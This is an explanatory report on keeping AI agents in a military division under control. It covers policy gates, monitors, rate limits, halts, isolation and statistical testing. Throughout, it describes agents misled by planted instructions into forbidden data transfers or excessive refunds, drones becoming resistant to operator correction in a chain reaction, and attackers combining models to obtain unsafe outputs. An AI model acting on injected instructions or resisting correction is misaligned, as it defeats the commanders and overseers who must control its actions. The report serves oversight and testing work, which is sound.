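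Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested a gate on running agents. In their main example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, which it then asks to send. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so to catch the violation, the monitor records which data went into each file.

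| | Agent A, no gate | Agent A, gate | Agent B, no gate | Agent B, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that caused a forbidden effect | 52 of 120 | 6 of 120 | 58 of 120 | 7 of 120 |
| Harmless tasks completed | 104 of 120 | 100 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

Both agents used small, older models, but the gate's stored history clearly mattered. In a separate test, the monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 without its record of those steps. Jamming would often leave a division with incomplete records, and with incomplete records the monitor caught 51. The gate also held every action it could not assess, which cut the completion of harmless tasks to 76.7%.

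People also find it hard to spot these violations. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny agents' requests. Those who saw an ordinary approval prompt approved 55% of the forbidden requests. The share was 32.5% with a full chronological log and 24.2% with a sentence that stated the combined effect and linked to the evidence, though the difference between these two could be due to chance. Volunteers took a median of 33 to 39 seconds to judge a request with either of these displays, against 16 with the ordinary prompt, so an officer using them would take longer to clear a long queue.

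### Three valid plans that clash

Harm can also arise when no agent has done too much of anything. In the vignette "Three cooks, one broth", Richard and colleagues describe a system that assigns supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three subagents and then combines their plans. Each plan is sound on its own, but the plans may assume different unit positions and timetables. Testing the subagents separately cannot reveal this conflict, because it arises only when the system combines the plans. Officers on a human staff would check each other's assumptions while coordinating the plans, but those checks disappeared when software took over the coordination.

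Suppose the repair company will cross the bridge at 06:00 and drive west. The fires agent plans to shell a launcher beside the western road at 06:10. The surveillance agent plans to move the drone watching that road elsewhere at 05:50. Each action would pass a gate that checked it alone, but together they could result in shells landing beside the company's trucks with nobody watching.

To catch this, the gate needs every plan's assumptions in fixed fields, such as where each unit will be, when, and with what supplies. It can then search for a unit in two places at once or a friendly unit inside a danger area. The gate must also add up the demand for each shared resource, because comparing plans in pairs can miss a shortage. If the division has 100 shells and three plans each need 40, any two plans fit, but all three together need 120. The gate will still miss assumptions that are missing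 from the plans, such as the fires agent's reliance on a drone that is about to leave.

When plans conflict, the operations officer has to decide which one gives way, because the choice depends on the commander's priorities. If the gate held the plan that arrived last, the fastest agent's plan would always prevail.

### Cascade severance

Sahoo uses the term "cascade severance" for a chain reaction in which a commander loses control of a whole group. Suppose an enemy takes over one of the eight drones and makes it fly erratically. The drones near it treat this as a threat and become more resistant to correction. That makes them look abnormal too, so other drones react to them. Each drone's reaction may be reasonable given what it has observed, yet the whole group can stop obeying the commander. Sahoo does not simulate this, and it does not happen in the constructed scenario, where all eight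 drones stay responsive throughout.

Whether a disturbance spreads can depend on how many drones each drone exchanges messages with. Suppose an abnormal drone has a 20% chance of disturbing each drone it is connected to. If it is connected to all seven others, it disturbs 7 × 0.2 = 1.4 drones on average, so the disturbance tends to grow. If it is connected to only three, it disturbs 0.6 on average, and the disturbance usually dies out after affecting about 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 drones. This is consistent with research that Richard and colleagues cite, in which the spread of an error depended more on how the agents were connected than on the error itself. A short call list therefore helps protect against chain reactions as well as unauthorized requests.

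Later agents in a chain do not reliably correct earlier mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a chain with a planner, an executor and a critic. In that study, a flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

Sahoo's main preventive measure is to have a drone report an abnormal neighbor to the operator without raising its own defenses. This breaks the loop, but it leaves the drone exposed if the threat is real and the operator is slow to answer.

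### Slowing, halting and isolating agents

A rate limit caps how often an agent may act or send messages. Reid and colleagues also recommend caps on the number of subagents running at once and on the resources they use. In the example with an average of 1.4, the disturbance reaches all eight drones in about four rounds, ignoring overlaps, which takes eight seconds at two seconds a round. A limit of one message a minute extends this to about four minutes, which is ample time for an officer who needs 40 seconds to respond. The limit slows the reaction but doesn't stop it, and it delays genuine warnings just as much.

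An automatic halt stops activity when it crosses a threshold. The best-known civilian example is in stock markets. On May 6, 2010, automated selling helped drive American stock index futures down sharply within minutes. The exchange's software paused trading in the main contract for five seconds, and the price then stabilized and began to recover, according to a joint report by the two federal market regulators. But many individual stocks kept falling on other markets, and more than 20,000 trades that afternoon were made at prices over 60% away from their levels moments earlier.

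For the division, this suggests that even a short pause can break a chain reaction, but it has to cover every channel through which the agents affect each other. Pausing the fires agent would not stop the allocation agent from moving units in response to the same false report. A pause is also riskier in battle than in a market, because drones are in the air and the enemy keeps moving. The pause should block new actions that are hard to undo, but keep navigation, sensing and defenses that a commander has already authorized running. As the Patriot launchers showed, ending the pause should not release the actions that have queued up.

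Isolation cuts off particular agents and lets the rest continue. In Sahoo's procedure, the system sends each drone a small, harmless correction, such as an order to shift a secondary sensor. It cuts off the drones that fail to respond correctly, regroups the others, and then tries to recover or shut down the isolated drones, starting with the most dangerous. The procedure begins when the share of drones that are responsive and following orders falls too low. If it starts at the alert level of 0.7, two of the eight drones could be out of control without triggering it, because the share would still be 0.75. For armed drones, it would be safer to isolate each one as soon as it fails a test.

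A jammed drone will also fail the test, even if nothing else is wrong with it. The system should therefore cut the drone's links to other drones but keep trying its link to the operator, who will need that link to recover the drone.

Cutting off an agent does not remove what it has already written. In the AI Village case, other agents kept finding the file that seemed to confirm the invented contact list. Mixing models from several companies had not stopped the error from spreading. The operator eventually banned the agent that had invented the list, after months of similar errors. If the division isolates its surveillance agent, the gate should also hold every pending action that relies on that agent's sightings until an officer has confirmed the sightings from another source.

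## Testing whether the checks work

Before agents can access real guns, a commander would want evidence that the gate, the tiers and the limits between agents work. Most published methods for getting this evidence come from civilian software. The few public results from military tests do not measure how well a gate stops an agent.

### Claims, evidence and the argument between them

An assurance case is a structured justification for trusting a system in a particular use. Richard and colleagues describe three parts: claims about what must be true for the system to be acceptable, evidence from what testers have observed, and an argument for why those observations support a claim about the system in the field.

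For the invented division, the claim might be that the gate never releases a strike request within 500 meters of a protected site unless a legal review is on file. The evidence might be that the gate stopped all 3,000 forbidden requests it received on a test range. The argument has to show that the gate at headquarters runs the same code and rules, has equally good data, and will face requests like those in the test. If the range used a complete no-strike list but the headquarters copy is missing a new clinic, the claim may be false even though every test result is correct.

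According to Richard and colleagues, agents mainly weaken the argument. A program can complete all the required tests and still learn little about how its agents will behave in the field. Someone outside the test organization usually decides whether to field the system, weighing the test results against need, cost and schedule.

### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

To find out what current tests assume, Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices from 26 public documents. They counted a practice only if the document specified what to examine, at what stage and against what criterion. They also interviewed about a dozen people they knew in military testing, procurement, AI evaluation and policy, for 30 to 60 minutes each. The practices rest on eight assumptions, and agents weaken all of them.

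| Tests assume that | With an agent |
|---|---|
| Behavior falls into classes that a few examples can represent | Two similar reassignments can have very different consequences |
| Testers can specify the inputs | The agent chooses which sources to query |
| The connected tools and systems are fixed | New tools and agents can join after certification |
| Repeated trials are independent and come from a stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory carries over |
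| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory changes behavior without a new software version |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Tests of the parts predict the whole | Agents act on each other's output |
| An operator can supervise the system | The agent may act too fast, or too often, for one person |

### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues propose replacing a broad claim such as "this system of agents is safe" with ten narrower ones, and look for methods that could support each.

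| Claim | Possible evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is trusted only for a defined role and context | Scenarios sampled from a declared operating domain, as for self-driving cars | War is harder to describe in advance than roads |
| Tests recognize a bad plan even if the final answer looks fine | Scoring each step of recorded runs | Models that act as judges can be manipulated |
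| High-consequence actions are checked against formal or semi-formal rules before commitment | Rule languages, contracts and proofs | Tests cover a narrow range of conditions |
| Testers can tell a real change in behavior from random variation | Many runs from the same starting point | A good average can hide severe local instability |
| Testers can trace a change to its cause and judge whether it was warranted | Logs, replays and altered memories | Few systems record where each memory came from |
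| Corrections reach everything that depends on the corrected item in time | Tracing every copy and summary | Damage can build up before all copies update |
| Testers can measure and explain how a group departs from what tests of its members predict | Repeating scenarios with different team structures | The combinations multiply quickly |
| Testers can observe and test the messages between agents | Deliberately distorted messages | Free text has no fixed specification |
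| Testers can trace a group's failure to its origin and describe how errors spread | Known faults planted at handoffs | A well-formed message can still be wrong |
| Testers can detect new capabilities or goals that emerge in the group | Monitoring for changes in behavior | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

The claim about high-consequence actions describes a policy gate. It is one of the easier claims to support because testers can examine a known piece of software at a known point without predicting everything the agent might propose. The claim, like the gate's rules, can cover a requirement that no strike fall inside a listed boundary, but not a requirement that every strike serve the commander's intent.

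The study relies on public documents, so it may miss solutions developed in classified programs. Formal documents also leave out much of what test crews do in practice. Richard and colleagues ran no experiments, and many of the remedies they found are untested in command and control. They find that the assumption of human supervision has weakened, but they do not assess how to restore it, which would require studying operators. This is a large omission for the division because every tier 4 action depends on an officer.

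### What a gate test has to measure

A useful test of the division's gate would cover at least six things.

| What to measure | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Forbidden actions let through | Send forbidden requests straight to the gate, including some just over each limit |
| Legitimate actions blocked | Send realistic requests that independent officers have already judged permissible |
| Actions that never reached the gate | Compare the gate's log with the logs of the guns, drones and tasking system |
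| Delay | Time each request from proposal to effect, over real radio links and at the busiest hour |
| Behavior when the gate fails | Overload it, and cut its power, data and links separately and together |
| Permission over time during an attack | Record every second whether the agent has permission while testers jam and deceive its sensors |

Actions that bypass the gate appear only in the receiving systems' records. If the fires system records 412 missions from agents and the gate permitted 409, three bypassed the gate.

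Testers should send forbidden requests themselves, because a well-behaved agent may rarely propose any. In Srivastava's invented refund example, a planted note leads the agent to attempt an excessive refund in 3 of 20 trials. Testers also force 25 excessive refunds, and none goes through. But the 95% interval for the success rate extends to 13.7%, so the test can't show that the rate is below the 10% limit set beforehand. The developers then add an independent check on the server, which blocks excessive refunds even though the note still misleads the agent. A separate team forces 60 attempts against the new setup. None succeeds, and the upper end of the interval falls to 6%.

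Comparing results with the gate on and off can show how much the gate contributes. In another of Srivastava's invented examples, failures cause harm in 12 of 40 cases without a control and in 1 of 80 with it, so the observed harm rate falls by a factor of 24. Dividing the upper bound on the harm rate with the control by the lower bound without it gives a ratio of 0.41, so a cautious tester would credit the control with only a 59% reduction.

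Safeguards can also fail together. If the gate misses 10% of forbidden requests and the officers miss 20%, 2% would get past both if their errors were independent. But if both rely on the same outdated map, as many as 10% could get through. Testers need to corrupt the shared map and measure how many forbidden requests get past both.

The last measure is the plot of permission over time that Oktenli recommends in the Modern War Institute article on recovery. Pentagon rules do not yet make it standard. One way to score the plot starts by defining p(t) as 1 when the agent has permission at second t and 0 otherwise, and v(t) as 1 when the true facts justify that permission and 0 otherwise. Testers know v(t) because they staged the scene.

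unsafe time = sum of p(t) × [1 − v(t)]

lost time = sum of [1 − p(t)] × v(t)

Suppose testers replace the launcher with an ambulance for one minute and jam the tracker for the first five seconds of every ten. With a single threshold, permission returns in every gap between bursts, which gives 30 seconds of unsafe time. If permission returns only after 30 consecutive clean seconds, there is no unsafe time, but the agent loses 25 seconds of legitimate permission because the last burst ends only five seconds before the launcher comes back. A test that checked only whether the agent fired might miss both the unsafe time and the lost permission.

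### What the Pentagon's test manual requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for operational testing (testing under realistic conditions) of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Many of these rules would suit agents. Testers must keep a set of test data that developers never see. They must evaluate the AI model together with the rest of the system and its users, and examine the consequences of errors. They must also assess whether users can recognize and react to unexpected behavior.

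Attack tests must include poisoned data and attempts to evade the AI, and simulations must explore failures and degraded conditions. Programs need criteria for when to retest after fielding. Test organizations must also support monitoring of the fielded system, including automatic alerts and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

However, the manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. This leaves out agents built on language models, although one passage covers planning for hallucinations during testing. The manual also covers systems that the department acquires through formal programs, which probably leaves out agents that staff build for themselves. Oktenli writes in the Modern War Institute article that the department "already requires the pieces" for testing how permissions recover. That is a fair description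 for a weapon with a conventional image classifier, but it overstates what the department requires for the division's agents. A gate made of ordinary rules is not generative AI, so the exclusion doesn't prevent testers from applying the same methods to the gate.

### How many clean trials are enough

The 95% upper bound for an error-free record, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of n clean independent trials in a row at failure rate p, equal to 5%. Since ln(0.05) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, the bound simplifies to

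p ≈ 3/n

A claim that the gate fails at most once in 10,000 requests therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure (29,956 by the exact formula). A single failure raises the bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so the same claim would need about 47,000 trials. If engineers fix the fault, they have a new version of the gate, and the trial count restarts from zero.

Whether a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 is good enough depends on how often agents make forbidden requests. If agents at each headquarters make five a day, one would get through about every 2,000 days at a single headquarters and about every 40 days across 50 headquarters.

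Sending 30,000 requests to a gate as fast as Fatmi's takes about a minute. If a complete agent run has 20 turns of five seconds each, 30,000 runs take about 35 days with one copy of the agent, or three and a half days with ten. Asking officers to judge 30,000 requests at 90 seconds each takes 750 hours. A practical advantage of keeping the gate outside the model is that it can be tested to this standard quickly.

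Writing the requests takes more work. The gate is deterministic, so sending one request 30,000 times amounts to a single trial. The requests have to differ in the ways that real ones would. Even then, the bound applies to the average error rate over requests like those in the test, while an enemy will look for requests that the gate gets wrong. Attack tests and proofs can cover some of the cases that random sampling misses.

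### Memory and changing tools

The 3/n rule fails when trials influence each other. Suppose testers run 300 sessions of 100 requests each, and the agent keeps its memory during a session. If it misreads an order at the start, it may repeat the mistake in many later requests. A standard correction from survey statistics estimates how many independent trials the results are worth:

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

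Here m is the number of requests per session and ρ is the correlation between results in the same session. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the 30,000 trials give about as much information as 2,750 independent ones. If there are no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 900 instead of 1 in 10,000. Testers can't estimate ρ from a test without failures, so they have to assume a value or count each session as one trial.

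Wiping the agent's memory before each trial keeps one trial from affecting the next, but the division will not use an agent with an empty memory. Testers could instead save the agent's memory at many points in realistic exercises, such as after the first night or a change of watch, and start each trial from a randomly chosen copy. A gate that checks each action separately avoids much of the problem, but testers should start a gate that keeps running totals from different totals.

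Tools that change during testing cause a different problem. If a map service is updated after trial 15,000, only the second half of the test applies to the current system, and those trials support a weaker bound of 1 in 5,000. The agent can also change its own inputs. If jamming leads it to consult another database, testers may not know whether the jamming or the database caused an error. Richard and colleagues recommend recording every source the agent uses. These records show what was involved in an error but don't prove what caused it.

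### Why single-agent tests do not certify a group

Three agents that pass separate tests may still fail together, because each one's inputs include text that another agent wrote. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker used two models together. Each model alone complied with less than 3% of the harmful requests, but the attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by using both. The experiment did not involve a military system or agents working for one commander, but it shows that models can be unsafe in combination even if each one refuses nearly all harmful requests on its own.

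The number of tests grows quickly when agents are tested as a group. If each of the three agents can be in ten relevant conditions, testers need 30 tests to cover each agent separately and 1,000 to cover every combination. With a fourth agent, covering every combination takes 10,000 tests. A well-chosen set of 100 tests can still cover every pair of conditions, but this is enough only if each failure depends on no more than two conditions. Richard and colleagues note that nobody has validated this assumption for agents.

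Random variation can also hide what the group of agents is doing. According to the cited research, seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents had reported effects smaller than the difference between one run and the next. The division would first have to run the same scenario many times to learn how much the results vary. It could then plant known errors at handoffs, such as a wrong grid reference or a missing limit, and record which agent or gate catches them. The division should retest the whole group whenever it adds or replaces an agent, even if the new agent has passed its own test.

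### When test results expire

Test organizations usually repeat tests when someone declares a new software version. But an agent's memory can change its behavior without a new version, so test results also need an expiry date and other conditions under which they stop being valid. Srivastava proposes a register that links each result to the model, prompts, tools, permissions, data and controls in the test, and a table that determines what happens to the result after a change.

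| How much the result depends on the changed part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Moderately | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Retest" means that the old result can support the existing authorization until a deadline but cannot justify giving the agent more freedom. For the division, a result about stopping strikes near hospitals would depend critically on the gate's rules and on the code that converts requests. If testers had sent the requests directly, the result would depend less on the agent's model, so a major model update would require a retest but would not immediately invalidate the result.

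The values in the table are untested defaults, and the scheme does not account for the combined effect of many small changes. The division could require a full retest after, for example, 20 patches or 90 days, whichever comes first.

To catch undeclared changes, testers can keep a frozen copy of the approved system and regularly give it some of the live agent's inputs. If the two systems' behavior starts to differ by more than normal variation, the approval should be reviewed. Richard and colleagues warn that a monitor that keeps updating its baseline for normal behavior may come to accept a slow decline. The frozen copy avoids this because it does not change.

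### What an audit record must contain

The fingerprints in the gate's log can prove that nobody altered a request or a fact, but investigators cannot recover the original from a fingerprint. To reconstruct why the gate permitted a strike, they need the underlying data:

- the full request, and the identity and version of the agent that made it
- the agent's instructions, available tools and memory at that moment
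- everything the agent had read for the task, with its source and time
- the chain of orders, requests and reports that led to the action
- the rules in force, the facts the gate used and the age of each fact
- the gate's answer and the rule that decided it
- who approved or refused, what they saw and when they answered
- what the guns or other systems actually did

With a complete record, investigators can replay the case using the saved model outputs and tool results instead of calling the live systems. They can then change one item at a time. For example, if the gate would have held the strike with a current no-strike list, the old list affected the gate's decision. To test the agent's part, they have to rerun the model several times with and without a suspect memory, because the model's output varies. Richard and colleagues caution that a replay reproduces only what the software recorded.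 If an officer gave an order over an unrecorded radio channel, the replay will not include it.

The agent also should not be able to edit the record. A drone that loses its link has to store its part of the record until it returns, and it may never return. Sending headquarters a short summary before each grave action, when the link allows, would preserve at least some evidence.

### What is public about tests of military agents

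No test results for Agent Network appear to be public. It is one of the department's priority AI projects (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*). According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, the department missed its July 2026 deadline for initial demonstrations of these projects and had not commented on their status by mid-August.

The latest public accuracy figures for Maven are from 2024 and may be badly out of date. In evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to War on the Rocks. These figures measure only object recognition in images, not how well an agent plans or how well a gate restrains it.

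The department has limited capacity to produce better evidence. Its operational test office lost about half its staff in 2025 and later dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list, according to a War on the Rocks commentary. The commentary adds that the department relies on vendors' own benchmarks, while policy calls for deploying new frontier models within 30 days of release. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, the congressional watchdog, counts 378 reported AI use cases across the department as of February, and the ones it examined include agentic AI. The Chief Digital and AI Office sets policy on responsible AI, but the military services and agencies carry it out. The report finds problems with collaboration and staffing.

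*Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Pentagon was still looking for a common test system in March 2026. The Pentagon wanted a system that could audit agents safely, simulate degraded networks, automate attacks on the models, and compare people, AI and mixed teams. These requirements cover much of what a gate test needs, but the request for proposals doesn't show that such a system exists.

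The Air Force has tested agentic workflows in experiments called DASH. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the team responsible, said all the hypotheses in the 2025 series proved true (Osborn, 2026, *Air Force AI Shortens Targeting & Attack From 10 Minutes*). The questions he described were whether AI was ready, how good it was and how much more work industry's tools needed. They did not include whether a safeguard would stop a forbidden action.
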